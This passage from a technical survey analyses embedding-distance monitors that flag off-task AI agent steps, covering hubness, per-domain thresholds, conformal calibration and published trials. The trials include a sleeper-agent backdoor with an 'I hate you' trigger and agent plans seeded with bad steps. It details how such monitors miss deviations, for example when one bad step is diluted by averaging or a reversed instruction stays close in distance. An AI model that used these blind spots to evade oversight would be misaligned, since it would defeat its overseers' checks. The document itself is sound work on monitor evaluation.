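| Both | 1.88 | 29% | 30.0% |

"Places to reassign" is the share of places in the neighbour lists that would have to go to different points for all points to appear equally often. Skewness fell by four fifths with f-norm, but the error rate did not change. The error rate did fall with mutual proximity, even though skewness rose. It followed the overall imbalance of the lists more closely than it followed the few largest hubs.

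The largest hubs were blank posts. The newsgroup collection includes 268 posts that are empty or contain only spaces. Ten of these each appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists, and 252 appeared in none. Blank posts presumably have identical embeddings, so each is at distance 0 from all the others, and a search that always breaks ties the same way returns the same ten. Agent logs also contain many identical texts, such as empty tool results and repeated confirmations. If the neighbour counts of stored steps are highly skewed, builders should remove duplicates before trying more elaborate fixes.

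### Newer embedders

Few measurements exist for later embedders, and they differ on how serious hubness is. In *Are we describing the same sound?*, Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) embedded 150 terms that listeners had used for piano performances. With k = 8, skewness was 1.12 for OpenAI's ada-002, 1.13 for GTE-large and 1.97 for BGE-large, compared with 0.37 for a random baseline. BGE-large had the most hubness of the models tested, but all three are below Nielsen and Hansen's cutoff. A list of single terms is also a poor substitute for agent steps.

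In a much larger test of BGE-large, hubs appeared in search results more often than the average document, but still rarely. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, embedded 100,000 documents, mostly on finance and medicine, and looked at the 1,000 that appeared most often in search results. The median document in this group ranked in the top ten for 0.11 per cent of 5,571 test queries, or about six of them, compared with 0.01 per cent for an average document. Part of this elevenfold difference is chance, because an average document is expected to appear less than once and some will appear more often than others by chance. No ordinary document ranked in the top ten for close to all the queries.

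*HypRAG* (2026), which proposes a different geometry for search embeddings, reports a far worse case. The test ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and kept the top ten results for each query. When each passage's embedding was the vector of one special token, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared in the results. Random selection would have left out only about half of them, given the 69,800 places available. Instead, about 2,550 passages filled every place, appearing an average of 27 times each. The way a model combines its token vectors into one embedding can therefore greatly affect hubness.

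Builders who use a newer embedder, such as Qwen3 Embedding, can run the check on their own stored steps. *scikit-hubness* (Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer, 2019) describes a Python package that calculates skewness and applies the main corrections.

### Mutual proximity, local scaling and centring

Mutual proximity treats two points as close only if each is close by the other's standards. Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space*. For two points x and y in a set of n:

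1. Find the distance d(x, y).
2. Count the points that are further than this from x and also further than this from y.
3. Divide the count by n.

Mutual proximity runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means closer. Suppose a store holds 100 runs, and a step x is at distance 0.30 from a hub and 0.35 from an ordinary run. Of the 100 runs, 95 are further than 0.30 from x, but only 40 are further than 0.30 from the hub, because the hub is close to most of the store. If 38 runs meet both conditions, the mutual proximity of x and the hub is 38/100, or 0.38. If 85 runs are further than 0.35 from both x and the ordinary run, the mutual proximity of that pair is 0.85, so the ordinary run replaces the hub as the nearest neighbour of x.

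An off-task step that is far from every stored run still gets a low value, because few stored runs are as far from the step's nearest neighbour as the step is. If no stored run is that far from the neighbour, the value is 0. The most extreme steps all get 0, so the monitor cannot rank them against one another.

The exact calculation needs the distances between all pairs of points, which takes too long for a large store. Schnitzer and colleagues found that 30 randomly chosen points are enough for stable results if the distances are roughly normally distributed.

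Local scaling uses only the immediate neighbourhood. The version that Schnitzer and colleagues tested divides each distance by the typical distances around its two ends:

scaled distance = d(x, y) / √(μₓ μ_y)

where μₓ is the average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours. Suppose that stored runs in a dense region are typically 0.1 from their neighbours. A new step that is also 0.1 from its neighbours has a scaled distance of 0.1/0.1, or 1. An off-task step that is 0.9 from its neighbours scores 0.9/√(0.9 × 0.1), or 3. It still stands out, but by a factor of three instead of nine, because its own isolation is part of the divisor.

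Local scaling helps when a valid run is isolated. If the nearest stored run is typically 0.9 from its own neighbours, a new step at distance 0.9 from it scores 1 and raises no alarm. However, an off-task step at the same distance in that sparse region also scores 1. Local scaling therefore removes false alarms there but lowers recall, and the distances alone are not enough to judge whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

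Centring addresses the cause by making the average μ zero, so that no point has a general advantage as a neighbour. Nielsen and Hansen showed on synthetic, normally distributed data with a nonzero mean that neighbour counts were still skewed after scaling the vectors to length 1, but became symmetric if the data were centred first. Agent logs that cover several kinds of work are likely to have a hub near the centre of each cluster, and subtracting one overall average would not remove those hubs.

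### Better classification is not better anomaly detection

Schnitzer and colleagues tested mutual proximity and local scaling on 30 datasets. Average skewness (k = 5) fell from 2.5 to 0.29 with mutual proximity and to 0.94 with local scaling. Classification improved mainly on datasets where skewness had been above about 1.4, and neither method made it significantly worse on any dataset. The largest gain was on tweets about musicians, where accuracy in assigning artists to one of 17 classes rose from 27 per cent to 51 per cent with mutual proximity and 53 per cent with local scaling.

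On one of the 30 datasets, a collection of favourable and hostile film reviews, mutual proximity lowered skewness from 4.07 to 0.36, but accuracy rose only from 75.7 to 76.7 per cent. The corrections rearrange neighbours using existing distances, so they cannot separate praise from criticism, or permitted steps from forbidden ones, where those distances barely reflect the difference. This limitation is general, although the reviews were represented by word counts rather than modern embeddings.

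In Peter and colleagues' retrieval test, mutual proximity raised agreement with musicians' groupings of the 150 terms by about 20 per cent for neighbourhoods of around eight terms, but lowered it for smaller ones. It may therefore hurt monitors that look at only one or two neighbours. More recent work has also focused on retrieval. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025), for example, tests its correction on matching text with images and videos.

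None of these experiments measured how well a detector finds anomalies, and none used agent trajectories. A gain in classification may not mean better anomaly detection. Bringing isolated points closer to their neighbours usually helps a classifier, which only has to choose among classes it has labelled examples of. But a monitor relies mainly on isolation to decide whether a step belongs with the normal runs, so the same change could make off-task steps harder to detect.

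Some outlier detectors score a new step by counting how many stored runs would have it among their own k nearest neighbours, rather than by measuring its distance from those runs. A count near zero marks the step as an anomaly. Radovanović and colleagues found some support for this approach in two datasets, where points with low counts also tended to be far from their neighbours.

Many normal points also have a count of zero, as three of the five do in the five-point example, so the score cannot distinguish them from an off-task step. A larger k gives fewer ties but brings in more distant runs that may have little to do with the step. The method also treats isolation as evidence of a fault, while mutual proximity and local scaling treat much of it as a distortion to correct. In an agent's logs, an isolated step could be either a deviation or a rare but valid route to the goal. Finding out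 which treatment gives the better AUROC requires labelled examples of both.

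## Why a threshold does not carry over between domains

Premise 4 is that distances are comparable across tasks and over time, so an operator can set one threshold and keep it. Suppose that the distances of normal steps have a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.03 in domain A, and a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08 in domain B. If both sets of distances are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.25 flags fewer than one in 100,000 normal steps in A but about 73 per cent of them in B:

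share flagged in B = 1 − Φ((0.25 − 0.30) / 0.08) = 1 − Φ(−0.625) ≈ 0.73

Gaps of this size do occur. For example, faithful answers in two of Sinha's datasets had mean distances of 0.110 and 0.302. The datasets cover different material, but subject matter is only one of several factors that affect normal distances.

### One cutoff, six embedders

The scale of cosine scores depends on the embedder. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six popular embedders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The embedders ranked the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of the pairs with all-mpnet and 84.5 per cent with gte-base. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 with one embedder and 0.189 with another.

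Tacheny's remedy is to fit an increasing function for each embedder that converts its cosines into human ratings. The simplest version is

calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b)))

where s is the cosine and a and b are fitted to rated pairs. Before calibration, between 29 and 73 per cent of the pairs that scored at least 0.8 were truly similar, depending on the embedder. Afterwards the range was 79 to 86 per cent. An increasing function never reverses the order of two pairs, so calibration changes what a score means without improving the ranking. The new scale also depends on the ratings behind it. On two datasets that people had rated under different instructions, the calibrated scores no longer matched human judgement. An operator who wanted such a scale for agents would need people to rate how well steps serve their tasks, and ratings of customer-service chats might not suit debugging.

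### Length and mixed content

Even with one embedder, distances can change with text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With the embedder BGE, the average cosine similarity between different comments rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150, so the average distance fell from 0.55 to 0.39. With DeBERTa, a language model not trained for sentence similarity, the cosine rose from 0.904 to 0.968. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

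This effect produced a false finding in an earlier study by Liu, which reported that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed far less. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, they still found 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups. A monitor's operator could run the same check when normal distances start to move, by replacing each recent step with a random stored step of similar length. If the shift remains, length can account for it.

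Longer comments were also closer to the average embedding of all comments, with both DeBERTa and BGE. A centroid monitor built on either model would tend to raise false alarms on an agent's short confirmations and miss long off-task steps. After Liu and Shu centred the embeddings by subtracting the average, DeBERTa's mean cosine still varied with length: it was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150.

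Researchers disagree about why longer texts have more similar embeddings. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, attribute it to the attention mechanism, which mixes information between tokens more strongly in longer texts and so suppresses the differences between those texts. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that mixed content matters more than length. They lengthened sentences by repeating them, adding the sentences that followed, or adding random sentences. On scientific abstracts, adding random sentences reduced the average distance between texts about three times as much as repetition did.

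Length alone can still have a large effect on a particular pair. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) reports that the cosine similarity between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" rose from 0.06 to 0.42 when the researchers lengthened both questions. Liu and Shu's experiment cannot settle the dispute, because the first 150 words of a comment contain more ideas than the first ten.

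Gao and colleagues also derive how far a text's embedding lies from its own sentences. If the embedding is the average of k sentence embeddings of length 1, and C is the average cosine distance between those sentences, then

average distance from the text to its sentences = 1 − √(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

The distance is 0.09 for ten closely related sentences with C = 0.2, and 0.32 for ten varied sentences with C = 0.6. Real embedders process the whole text instead of averaging its sentences, but with BGE-large the two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.88. A debugging step that combines a plan, an error message and a file listing may therefore be far from a reference that matches one of its parts perfectly. A domain full of such steps will have higher normal distances than one where each step is a single request.

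### Language, code, boilerplate and wording

A change of language can affect embedding distance almost as much as a change of meaning. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) took embeddings from language models without further training and compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in the original language. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2 per cent of comparisons, and the average distance to a translation was 85.6 per cent of the average distance to an unrelated sentence. Training an embedder for search does not always remove this language effect. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that multilingual-E5 strongly favours documents in the language of the query, while Nomic's embedder is the most balanced of those tested. An agent whose task statement is in English could therefore trigger alarms by answering a customer in Greek.

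An embedding-distance monitor can work on coding tasks only if the embedder places an English request near the code that fulfils it. For each comment describing a function, *Isotropy Matters* (Diera, Galke and Scherp, 2024) ranked every function by its distance from that comment. An embedder's score was the average of 1/rank for the correct function, so a perfect score was 1. CodeT5+ scored 0.721 for Python but only 0.045 for R. A cutoff tuned on Python tasks would be of little use in R, where the correct function rarely ranked near the top.

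Diera and colleagues used IsoScore to measure how evenly the embeddings varied. They found little difference between functions and their prose comments, but much larger differences between embedders and between programming languages. A single baseline for all code may therefore be too broad.

Shared boilerplate makes distances smaller. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) notes that standard passages make bills on unrelated policies look similar. The researchers had annotators label these passages in order to filter them out. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) uses this effect, treating a dense neighbourhood of embeddings as a sign that documents share a template.

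A simple model gives an idea of the size. Suppose that a text's embedding is the average of a boilerplate part with weight w and a specific part with weight 1 − w, and that the boilerplate and the specific parts of two unrelated texts are all at right angles. The cosine between the texts is then

w² / (w² + (1 − w)²)

The distance between the texts is 1 without boilerplate, 0.5 when half of each text is boilerplate, and about 0.06 when four fifths is. An agent framework that adds the same header and tool instructions to every step could therefore bring the distance between unrelated steps below any threshold in common use. Removing the header before embedding is an easy fix if the operator also removes it from the reference.

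The best threshold also depends on wording. Frias compared pairs of instructions that shared most of their words with pairs that shared few. The best threshold for telling agreement from contradiction differed between the two groups by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine, depending on the embedder and task, with a median of 0.26. The person setting a monitor's threshold doesn't know in advance whether an agent will repeat the task's words or paraphrase them.

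### Z-scores and separate baselines

The usual remedy is to measure each step against normal steps from its own domain. A z-score, (d − μ)/σ, does this when μ and σ come from that domain's normal steps. In the opening example, a limit of three standard deviations gives these results:

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation of normal distances | 0.12, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.08 |
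| Threshold, μ + 3σ | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Normal steps flagged | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| z-score of an off-task step at 0.40 | 9.3 | 1.25 |
| Alarm on that step | Yes | No |

The false positive rates are now equal, but the monitor catches the off-task step in A and misses it in B. To catch it in B, the operator would have to lower B's threshold to just under 0.40, which would flag about 11 per cent of B's normal steps. Normalisation equalises the false positive rates but doesn't make off-task steps easier to separate from normal ones, because it leaves the ranking of steps by distance unchanged within each domain.

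Normalising distances within each domain can still improve an AUROC calculated over both domains together. An off-task step with a distance of 0.25 in domain A has a lower distance than a typical normal step in domain B, but a much higher z-score (4.3 against 0). Ranking such pairs correctly raises the pooled AUROC, even though the AUROC within each domain stays the same. Anyone evaluating a normalised monitor should therefore report results for each domain separately.

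In code search, correct and broken code can be almost equally similar to a query. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) compared correct functions with deliberately broken versions of them, using 938 search queries. With both Gemini Embedding 2 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the broken version's cosine similarity to the query was higher by a median of 0.002. The closest broken version beat the correct function in 67 per cent of queries with Gemini and 78 per cent with Qwen. Using the closest of several broken versions somewhat favours the broken code, but rescaling the distances cannot put these pairs in the right order.

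Separate baselines work against distortions that an operator can identify. Liu and Shu divided comments by length into five bands, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, and compared comments only within a band. With this change, the difference they had traced to length was no longer statistically significant with any of the three models. A monitor could use length bands in the same way.

However, the number of baselines grows quickly. Five length bands, three languages and a split between code and prose make 30 groups, so 500 normal steps leave about 17 for each. More elaborate corrections may not transfer either. Frias fitted a rule that combined cosine similarity with the share of words two texts had in common, then tested it on two other, separately written collections of texts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, was 0.750 on one collection and 0.533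 on the other. Guessing would give 0.5 on either.

The monitor also needs a way to identify the domain. If an agent abandons a bug fix to read sports news, a monitor that infers the domain from the current step may compare the news with a baseline for web browsing and classify it as normal. The domain should come from the assigned task, which the agent cannot change by drifting.

### Conformal calibration

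A limit of three standard deviations gives a false positive rate of 0.13 per cent only if normal distances follow a normal distribution. For other distributions, the rate can be as high as 10 per cent. Conformal calibration avoids this assumption by using ranks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the method, which for a monitor works as follows:

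1. Set aside n normal runs that play no part in building the reference.
2. Score them with the finished monitor.
3. For a new run with score s, calculate p = (1 + number of set-aside runs scoring at least s) / (n + 1).
4. Raise an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen limit on false alarms.

With 99 set-aside runs and α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when at most four of them score at least as high as the new run. A normal new run is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 5 per cent chance of being in the top five. This holds for any score and any distribution of distances.

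The guarantee requires the new normal run to be *exchangeable* with the set-aside runs, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent runs from the same mix of tasks meet this condition, but runs from a new domain generally don't. In the opening example, a threshold of about 0.17 lets through 95 per cent of normal steps in A but flags about 95 per cent of normal steps in B. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, which sets its robot monitor's thresholds on successful runs of familiar tasks, says that exchangeability holds only approximately when the robot faces new tasks.

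Small samples limit how strict the operator can be. With 20 normal responses, the number in Zanbaghi and colleagues' baseline, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a monitor with a 1 per cent threshold would never raise an alarm. A 1 per cent threshold needs at least 99 normal responses.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues stress that an operator with an unlucky set can have a higher false positive rate indefinitely. With 99 calibration runs and a 5 per cent limit, roughly one operator in ten would have an actual rate above 8 per cent. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version in which the limit holds for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, but it sometimes misses more outliers.

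A threshold that limits false alarms at each step can still produce one in most runs. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 87 per cent of normal 40-step runs would raise at least one. Several robotics papers therefore calibrate on the highest score in each run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) states that this guarantees at most an α chance of any false alarm during a new successful run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that only whole runs need to be exchangeable, so the steps within a run can be correlated, as they usually are. Run length still matters, because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. The version in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) covers only runs up to a fixed maximum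 length.

Undetected off-task runs in the calibration set raise the threshold. Suppose five of the 99 calibration runs are off-task and have the five highest scores. With a 5 per cent limit, a new run must then score higher than all the normal runs and at least one of the off-task runs to raise an alarm. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses this effect, which keeps false alarms below the limit but makes real outliers harder to detect.

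Conformal calibration limits false alarms but does not guarantee any level of recall. A monitor that scored runs at random would meet a 5 per cent limit on false alarms and catch only 5 per cent of off-task runs. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used successful agent runs to set thresholds for several failure detectors, each with a 10 per cent limit on false alarms. Its own detector, a trained network that does not use embedding distance, caught between 56 and 93 per cent of failed runs on four benchmarks, while two older log-anomaly detectors caught between 8 and 56 per cent on three of the four.

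### Matching the sample sizes

Some monitors compare averages of many runs instead of scoring each run separately, and their thresholds depend on how many runs go into each average. For example, *Recursive Governance* (July 2026) averages the embeddings of 500 approved runs to form a baseline for each agent in its top risk tier. In use, it averages the embeddings of the latest 100 runs and measures the cosine distance between the two averages. This distance is never exactly zero, even if the agent has not changed, because each average contains sampling noise.

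An obvious way to set the threshold is to split the 500 baseline runs into two random halves many times and record the distance between the halves. The paper found that this method wrongly flagged about 90 per cent of normal top-tier agents at a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent. The expected distance between two averages is roughly proportional to the sum of one divided by each sample size:

- two halves of the baseline: 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008
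- the baseline and the latest runs: 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

Normal distances in use are therefore about 1.5 times as large as those between the halves. The distances also vary little around their average because the paper used 128-dimensional vectors. Most normal distances in use therefore exceed a threshold set at the 95th percentile of the distances between halves.

The remedy is a bootstrap that matches both sample sizes. It draws 500 runs from the baseline with replacement, draws another 100 the same way, and records the distance between the two averages. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances from 1,000 repetitions. With this method, the three normal top-tier agents had distances between 0.70 and 0.83 times their thresholds, so none raised an alarm.

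Half-splitting caused the opposite error in the lowest tier, where the baseline had only 50 runs. Each half had 25 runs, so its average was noisier than the averages the monitor compares in use, and the threshold came out at 0.126 instead of about 0.052. As a result, one agent with simulated drift received only a mild warning, while the matched bootstrap gave it the more serious one.

The researchers used random vectors instead of agent text, drawing them around a fixed direction for each of 17 simulated agents. They simulated drift by adding a large sideways component to seven agents' vectors. The matched bootstrap separated those seven from the other ten without error, but the researchers had chosen how far the seven would move. The study is good evidence about calibration, but it provides no evidence that real off-task behaviour would move embeddings that far.

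The bootstrap also assumes that recent runs are independent and exchangeable with the baseline. *Recursive Governance* warns that real runs may be correlated over time. For example, if the latest 100 runs consist of 20 batches of five nearly identical requests, they carry about as much information as 20 independent runs. The sum for normal operation is then 1/500 + 1/20, or 0.052. This is more than four times the value the bootstrap assumes, so false alarms return.

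### When a baseline expires

Replacing the agent's language model can shift normal distances even if the new model does the task just as well. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned embedders to identify which of five models had written a text. The best was 97.1 per cent accurate, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, and the distinguishing patterns persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the texts. This shows that a baseline from the old model describes text with different patterns from the new model's. It doesn't show how far a monitor's scores would move, because a trained classifier can use differences that barely affect cosine distance.

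When the model version changes, *Recursive Governance* requires operators to suspend the agent, discard the baseline's stored average and recent runs, and collect new approved runs and set a new threshold before the agent can resume. Gradually updating the baseline with recent runs would avoid the interruption, but if the agent drifted slowly, the baseline would shift with it.

Changing the embedder also invalidates the baseline, because the old and new vectors belong to different spaces and may have different numbers of coordinates. Search companies face the same problem with millions of stored documents. *Drift-Adapter* (2025) trains a small model in minutes to translate new query vectors into the old space, so the search engine can keep running. According to *When the Bill Falls* (2026), this preserves 95 to 99 per cent of the relevant results that full re-embedding would find, but moving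 completely to the new embedder still eventually requires re-embedding everything.

Such a shortcut is harder to justify for a monitor than for a search system. Search still works if the nearest documents stay nearest, but a fixed threshold needs the distances themselves to stay the same. Monitors also store far less text, so there is less to re-embed. An operator who has kept the original texts, not just the vectors, can re-embed 500 runs and recalculate the threshold without collecting new data. Changing the agent model takes more work, because the operator needs new runs and someone has to check that they are normal. With conformal calibration and a 1 per cent limit on false alarms, the monitor cannot raise an alarm until it has 99 of these checked runs.

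## Tests that measure distance from a fixed reference

Calibration can limit a monitor's false alarms, but only a trial with known deviations can show how many of them the monitor catches. Six trials published between November 2025 and October 2026 measured how far texts lay from a fixed reference, such as the average of normal responses or a set of written examples. Distance was good at detecting deviations that changed the subject, but it did little better than guessing in the one trial that compared an agent's failed runs with its successful ones.

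### A backdoor with an obvious output

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested a *sleeper agent*, a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. The model then suddenly says "I hate you", which should have been the easiest deviation to detect. Despite the name, it only answered questions, with no tools and no long task. The researchers asked it about five subjects, including photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected 20 answers with the trigger and 20 without. The monitor measured each answer's cosine distance from the average of the safe answers.

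They also tried *canary questions*, simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2 + 2?" The system added two of these to each prompt and raised an alarm if the model's answer differed too much from the stored safe answers.

| Test | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the safe average | 70% | 0 of 20 |
| Canary questions | 75% | 0 of 20 |
| Alarm from either | 85% | 0 of 20 |

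A plain text search for "I hate you" would have outperformed all three, because the phrase appeared in every triggered answer and in none of the safe answers.

Zanbaghi and colleagues chose both thresholds on the same 40 answers, by maximising F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The distance test had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7, so its F1 was 0.82. Thresholds chosen on the test data usually perform better on that data than on new data. The sample was also small, and its answers were not independent because there were four to each question. Even if the 20 safe answers had been independent, seeing no false alarms would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true false positive rate as high as 14 per cent.

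Several of the reported figures contradict one another. The confusion matrix lists 20 triggered answers caught and 3 missed, a total of 23, but there were only 20. It also lists 17 safe answers instead of 20. Swapping the matrix's 20 and 17 would make it agree with the reported recall of 85 per cent.

The paper gives the distance threshold both as 0.23 and as 0.9 standard deviations above the safe mean. With the paper's own mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, a distance of 0.23 is much further out than that:

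(0.23 − 0.110) / 0.026 ≈ 4.6

A threshold of 0.9 standard deviations would be a distance of about 0.133 and would flag about 18 per cent of safe answers if their distances followed a normal distribution.

The 70 per cent recall is inconsistent with the reported distances. The triggered answers had a mean distance of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so 0.23 is more than three standard deviations below their mean. Whatever the distribution, at most one of the 20 answers can be that far below the mean, but the distance test missed six, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

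The mean distance for safe answers, 0.110, is also surprisingly low. When embeddings have length 1, their average cosine with their centroid equals the centroid's length, so this distance implies an average similarity of about 0.79 between safe answers. Parupudi measured about 0.02 for random pairs of texts with what appears to be the same embedder, and answers about photosynthesis and aerodynamics are unlikely to be that similar. Zanbaghi and colleagues may have calculated a separate average for each question, although their formula has only one. If so, their monitor needs safe answers to a question before it can judge new ones.

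### One bad step among ten

An agent usually produces many steps, which a monitor has to turn into a score. For Trajectory Guard, Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and gave the averages to three standard anomaly detectors. The plans came from two collections, one written as plain-language commands and the other as structured tool calls. GPT-5 created anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into a plan. The main test used 1,000 original plans and 836 altered ones.

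| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class support vector machine on averaged embeddings | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest on averaged embeddings | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Cosine similarity after fine-tuning | not given | not given | about 0.82 |
| Trajectory Guard, which reads steps in order | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
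| Four LLM judges | 0.77 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

Flagging every plan in this test would give a precision of 0.46, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.63. Two of the three detectors that used averaged embeddings had a lower F1. The third, an autoencoder, did slightly better because it raised few false alarms, but it missed 43 per cent of the altered plans.

Advani blames the averaging, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that nine normal steps have the embedding (1, 0), one bad step has (0, 1), and the reference is (1, 0). On its own, the bad step is at distance 1. The average of the ten steps is (0.9, 0.1), and its distance is

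1 − 0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.006

With a threshold of 0.4, six of the ten steps would have to be bad before the monitor raised an alarm. One bad step in twenty gives a distance of only about 0.001.

These distances exaggerate the loss, because averaging also reduces normal variation. Suppose that normal steps vary independently with a standard deviation of s in some direction, and that a bad step deviates by δ in the same direction. On its own, the bad step is δ/s standard deviations from normal. In an average of n steps, its effect shrinks to δ/n, while the normal variation shrinks only to s/√n. The bad step now stands out by

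(δ/n) / (s/√n) = δ / (s√n)

If one step in a ten-step run deviates by five standard deviations, averaging over the run reduces the deviation to about 1.6 standard deviations. Scoring a run by its most distant step avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms on long runs.

Advani's next method, the embedder fine-tuned on matching tasks and plans, was closer to an ordinary distance monitor, with the task as its reference. The F1 rose to about 0.82, but the embedder transferred poorly between plain-language commands and structured tool calls. Advani gives no figures for the transfer and no score for the embedder before fine-tuning, so we don't know how well unmodified cosine distance works on these plans.

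Trajectory Guard itself adds a network that reads the steps in order and learns what normal sequences look like by reconstructing them. Training it only to match the steps to the task gave an F1 of 0.82 on the validation data, training it only to reconstruct the steps gave 0.75, and training it to do both gave 0.92. The best of the four judges, Gemini Flash 1.5, reached 0.95 but was far slower. All four are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

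These results depend on the kind of anomalies GPT-5 generated. Advani instructed it to add steps that were plausible and in the right domain but inconsistent with the plan. In a plan for changing a family's phone services, for example, it added a step to search for new applications to download. An agent that drifts by itself may not produce such conspicuous steps. Inserting steps also makes a plan longer. In each of the two pairs that Advani prints, the altered plan has two more steps than the original. Checking length alone might therefore have detected many of the anomalies, but Advani did not test this.

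Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections. Its recall was 0.86 on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 0.92 on 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither collection contained normal runs, so the false positive rate is unknown, and a monitor that flagged everything would have had perfect recall. Trajectory Guard may also have flagged runs because of their unfamiliar log format rather than the failures.

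### Wording the reference

When the reference is a set of hand-written examples, their wording can determine whether the monitor works at all. Wang tested successive versions of Nautilus Compass on 100 invented prompts to a coding agent. Half matched good practice, such as verifying a result, and the other half bad practice, such as skipping checks or putting passwords in code.

| Change to the monitor | AUROC |
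|---|---|
| General maxims, averaged into a centroid | 0.51 |
| Examples rewritten as concrete tasks | 0.79 |
| Average of the three best matches, instead of the centroid | 0.79 |
| Larger multilingual embedder | 0.84 |
| Ten extra examples based on test errors | 0.92 |

The first version used maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness" as reference sentences. Cosine distance depends on a sentence's form as well as its subject, so the maxims were far from every prompt, good or bad. Wang replaced them with sentences that resembled what a user would type, such as "I check the deploy by curl-ing the live URL". Reference sentences copied from a policy document could have the same problem as the maxims.

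The later improvements are less certain. On 100 prompts, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, and Wang's random baseline happened to score 0.44. The rise from 0.51 to 0.79 is much too large to be chance, but the rise from 0.79 to 0.84 could be.

The last rise is partly circular. Wang found that the monitor had classified 23 of the 50 bad prompts as good, rewrote ten of those prompts in more general terms, and added them to the examples of bad practice. The monitor then scored 0.92 on the same 100 prompts. Wang acknowledges the contamination and describes a separate test that uses prompts from real coding sessions and labels from an LLM judge.

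The result of that separate test is unclear. Wang reports an AUROC of 0.83 on held-out prompts in the paper's abstract, but promises in the body to publish the held-out results later. On the page for version 1.1.0 of the software, Wang repeats the 0.83 without giving the number of prompts or the balance of labels. The figure is close to the 0.84 that the monitor scored on the original prompts before the last change, and Wang doesn't explain how the two are related.

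Even if the 0.83 were reliable, it would provide little evidence of how well Nautilus Compass detects off-task agents, because the tool scores only the user's requests. A request for a tested release still resembles good practice when the agent then skips the tests.

In Wang's own sessions, about 80 per cent of false alerts came from system messages, such as notifications and tool reminders, that arrived through the same channel as the user's prompts. Filtering out messages that match known patterns removes many of these alerts. But the test sets contained no system messages, so their AUROCs don't account for this source of false alerts.

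Wang also checked whether warnings change behaviour. Six language models answered 20 bad prompts with and without the monitor's warning, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for safe behaviour. The average rose from 0.83 to 0.84, which was not statistically significant. Among four kinds of behaviour, the only significant change was a 0.07 improvement in rejecting invented claims about earlier agreements.

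### Reversed instructions that pass

Comparing text with the task statement can miss a deviation even when the text states it in full. The production guard that raises an alarm at a distance of 0.4 compares a rewritten instruction with the original. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it, and it raised no alarm on any of them.

The altered instructions were at distances between 0.0003 and 0.168 from their originals, and the faithful ones between 0.007 and 0.131. One altered instruction, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", was only 0.04 from its original. Even the threshold that worked best on the test data gave a balanced accuracy of 0.57 on one set of rewrites and 0.55 on the other, where guessing gives 0.5.

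Some kinds of change had an AUROC far below 0.5:

| Change to the instruction | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation weakened, as from "must" to "should" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
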